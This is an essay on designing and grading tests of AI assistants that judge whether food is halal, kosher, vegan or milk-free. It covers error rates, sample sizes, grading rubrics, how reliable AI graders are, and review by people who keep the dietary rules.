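### The same error rates on two shelves

A false-yes rate doesn't tell a shopper how often the assistant's yeses are wrong, because that also depends on what the shop sells. Suppose a model says yes to 87.5 per cent of compliant products and 5 per cent of the others. A user asks about 1,000 products on each of two shelves:

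| | Mostly compliant shelf | Mostly non-compliant shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant products | 800 | 200 |
| Correct yeses | 700 | 175 |
| Other products | 200 | 800 |
| False yeses | 10 | 40 |
| Share of yeses that are wrong | 1.4% | 18.6% |

The first shelf might be in a halal grocer's and the second in the sweets aisle of an ordinary supermarket. The model behaves the same way in both, but almost one in five of its "yes" answers is wrong on the second.

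If a user wants no more than 1 per cent of the yeses to be wrong, the model's false-yes rate could be as high as about 3.5 per cent on the first shelf, but only about 0.22 per cent on the second. A developer who publishes only the share of yeses that are wrong could make a model look safer by adding more certified products to the test. It is better to publish separate rates for compliant and non-compliant items, along with an estimate of how often users ask about each kind.

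### How many items the test needs

A team that finds no false yes in 20 packets has learned little, because a model that wrongly approves one packet in ten would make no mistakes in 20 about 12 per cent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, one can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is at most 3/*n*.

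By this rule, getting no false yes in 300 non-compliant items supports a rate below 1 per cent, because a model with a true rate of 1 per cent would get through all 300 without one only about 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the model gives one false yes, the test needs about 475 items to support the same claim. Supporting the supermarket shelf's rate of 0.22 per cent would take about 1,360 items without a false yes, and supporting a rate of one in 10,000, which someone with a severe allergy might want, would take about 30,000.

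Each observance needs its own 300 items. If the 300 were split into 75 each for halal, kosher, vegan and milk-free food, a perfect result would support only the claim that the false-yes rate for each is below 4 per cent. A reasonable plan would use 300 forbidden, 300 undetermined and 300 compliant items per observance, or 3,600 for all four, plus the disputed questions. A much smaller test can still expose a bad model, since one with a false-yes rate of 10 per cent would almost certainly make a mistake within 50 items.

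The items also have to be different products. If the team asks about each of 30 products in ten wordings, it collects 300 replies, but the ten replies about one product will often be right or wrong together. In the worst case, the 300 replies are only as informative as 30 independent ones, and a perfect score supports an error rate below 10 per cent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing such tests, reports that margins of error can be more than three times as large once they allow for repeated questions. It also warns that one model's score can change between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. The team should therefore run each question several times and calculate the margins of error by product.

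Even a correct calculation applies only to products like those in the sample. A team that deliberately collects difficult packets will find more errors than ordinary users would encounter. It should keep those packets in a separate set and draw the main sample at random from what shops sell and people ask about.

### What counts as a yes

Before grading anything, the team has to decide whether "These are probably halal, but recipes can vary" counts as an abstention. Atif and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention only if it was "I don't know", so "The label doesn't give the source of the E471" would count as an answer. Xie and colleagues define abstention much more broadly, including replies that express uncertainty or essential caveats. The "probably halal" reply might then count as an abstention, although many users would buy the biscuits after reading it.

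For status questions, the grader should classify each reply by what a shopper would think it allows them to eat. "Probably halal" counts as a yes, and "I can't tell, because the label doesn't give the source" counts as an abstention. The team should use examples to agree on how to classify borderline phrases before the test, so that nobody can reclassify them after seeing which model used them.

### A rubric from Islamic finance

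Elbadry and colleagues' rubric for written fatwa answers is a useful starting point. The grader, an AI model, is given the question, a reference answer and the model's reply, but not the model's name. It awards up to 4 points for the main ruling and its key justification, 2 for the conditions and exceptions, 2 for accuracy, 1 for clear Arabic and 1 for directness. It also reports six serious faults separately: omitting a condition that changes the ruling, avoiding a clear ruling, contradicting the reference, treating something unlawful as acceptable, inventing sources and going off topic.

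The faults about conditions and evasion are useful to test together, because a model can't avoid the first by giving a blunt yes or the second by giving only a list of qualifications.

Suppose a Muslim asks about the biscuits, and the reference answer is that their status can't be determined because of the E471 and the flavouring. A grader might score four replies like this:

| Reply | Ruling (4) | Conditions (2) | Accuracy (2) | Clarity and directness (2) | Total |
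|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, they're made with vegetable shortening." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "I can't tell. Ask a scholar." | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| "I can't tell, because the label doesn't give the source of the E471." | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| The same, with the flavouring and a question for the maker | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The second reply loses most of the points for the ruling because a verdict without a reason earns little credit under the rubric. Neither it nor the third reply can give a yes or no, but only the second is evasive, because it doesn't name the missing fact. The grader can make this distinction only if the reference answer states that the status can't be determined.

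But the total is a poor measure of safety. A model that gave the best reply 95 times in 100 and the false yes five times would average 9.6, while one that always left out the flavouring but never gave the false yes would average 9.0. The team should therefore report false yeses separately and use the rubric only to compare the quality of the other replies. It could also replace the point for clear Arabic with one for giving the source and date, and award the last point only for naming the right person to ask.

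### Can an AI do the grading?

With several versions of thousands of items, people can't read every reply, so an AI will have to do much of the grading. Elbadry and colleagues compared their AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two experts on 200 answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the experts' average and typically differed from it by about 0.6 points out of 10.

Changing the grader had a larger effect. When GPT-4o graded the fatwa answers instead, Gemma 3 27B rose from 5.2 to 7.4 and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 4.7 to 2.2. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the rankings held. That is true of the best and worst models, but Llama 3.1 70B dropped below five models it had outscored under the first grader. A difference of a point or two from a single AI grader is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

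Agreement can also depend on language. Atif and colleagues measured it with a statistic on which 1 is perfect, 0.8 or more is reliable, and anything below about 0.67 is too weak even for tentative conclusions. In English, two people scored 0.82 with each other, GPT-4o scored 0.77 with the people, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.73. In Arabic, the figures were 0.69, 0.68 and 0.46. Because a grader that is passable in English can be poor in Arabic, as Claude 3.5 Haiku would have been, the team needs to check its grader against people in every language it tests.

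Two AI graders that agree may also share a mistake. In Xie and colleagues' study, three AI graders agreed on 89 per cent of the answers and 92 per cent of the abstentions, but the main grader matched human judgments only 84 per cent of the time. A grader that disagrees with people on 16 per cent of replies can't measure a false-yes rate of 1 per cent. People should therefore read every reply to the main set of forbidden and undetermined items. At a minute each, 600 replies take ten hours per observance. The AI grader can grade the repeated versions, while people check every false yes it reports and a random sample of the replies it passes.

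### Review by people who keep the rules

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 3 of the 300 products marked as forbidden are really permitted, a perfect model will appear to have a false-yes rate of 1 per cent. At least two people should check each item, and one of them should follow the dietary rule being tested.

Kadous and colleagues built a website for this kind of review. A reviewer reads the guidance for their tradition and a sample of ten scenarios, and approves or corrects the user's question, the push, the grading guidance and the AI graders' verdicts on real replies. The Jewish reviewer's corrections changed the tradition's guide and the grading guidance for four scenarios. Average scores barely changed, but the sample covered only ten of the 48 Jewish scenarios, so a full review would probably have found more to correct. The reviewer of a food test should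 therefore see every item.

A single reviewer can also turn one group's practice into the standard for everyone. Kadous and colleagues first wrote 100 Protestant scenarios with one guide for six groups of churches. With that guide, models averaged +0.79 on the Lutheran scenarios and +0.32 on the Methodist ones. They concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, so they replaced the whole set with questions to which seven Protestant traditions gave the same practical advice.

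A food test should keep disputed questions, such as those about mussels and pig gelatine, because these are where users most need to know whose rule the assistant is applying. Elbadry and colleagues kept the disputed questions, about 14 per cent of their fatwa set, and accepted any legitimate ruling. That works when the user hasn't named a school. But if a user who says they are Hanafi asks about mussels, the Maliki ruling is wrong for them, so the answer key needs a separate entry for each school or certifying body.

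The reviewers' backgrounds can affect these entries. Atif and colleagues knew the Hanafi school best, and they corrected errors they noticed in several entries. The Hanafi part of their key may therefore have fewer errors than the rest, which could partly explain GPT-4o's higher score on Hanafi law. A team should recruit a reviewer for each school before comparing a model's results across schools.

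### Shoppers and changing products

Graders read each reply to the end, but a shopper may stop after the first line. Elbadry and colleagues found that human fatwas were most often about 50 words long and the models' answers about 300, without a matching gain in accuracy. Under a rubric like theirs, a warning in the last sentence of a long reply can get full marks even if few users would read that far.

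Only an experiment with shoppers can show what they notice in a reply. The team could show Muslim volunteers a photograph of the biscuits and one of two replies on a phone, then ask whether they would buy the packet and what else they needed to know. If half of them would buy it after reading a reply that the graders marked as an abstention, that reply has the same effect as a yes. The volunteers should include people who accept a manufacturer's word and people who eat only certified food, since the same reply may lead them to different decisions.

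Test results also go out of date as products change. In July 2025, Jiang and colleagues checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests of factual knowledge. Between 24 and 64 per cent of the recorded answers no longer matched what the researchers found online. Their search method was only about 90 per cent accurate, so some of the mismatches may be search errors. On 17 to 24 per cent of these questions, depending on the test, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the recorded answer was out of date.

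A food test that still listed Snapple Fruit Punch as non-kosher after a kosher version reached the shops would mark an assistant wrong for correctly reporting the kosher symbol on the new bottle. The team should recheck every entry on the day of each run, remove products that have left the shops and add new ones. It should also report results separately for products that changed after the model's training ended, which would show whether an assistant relies on memory.
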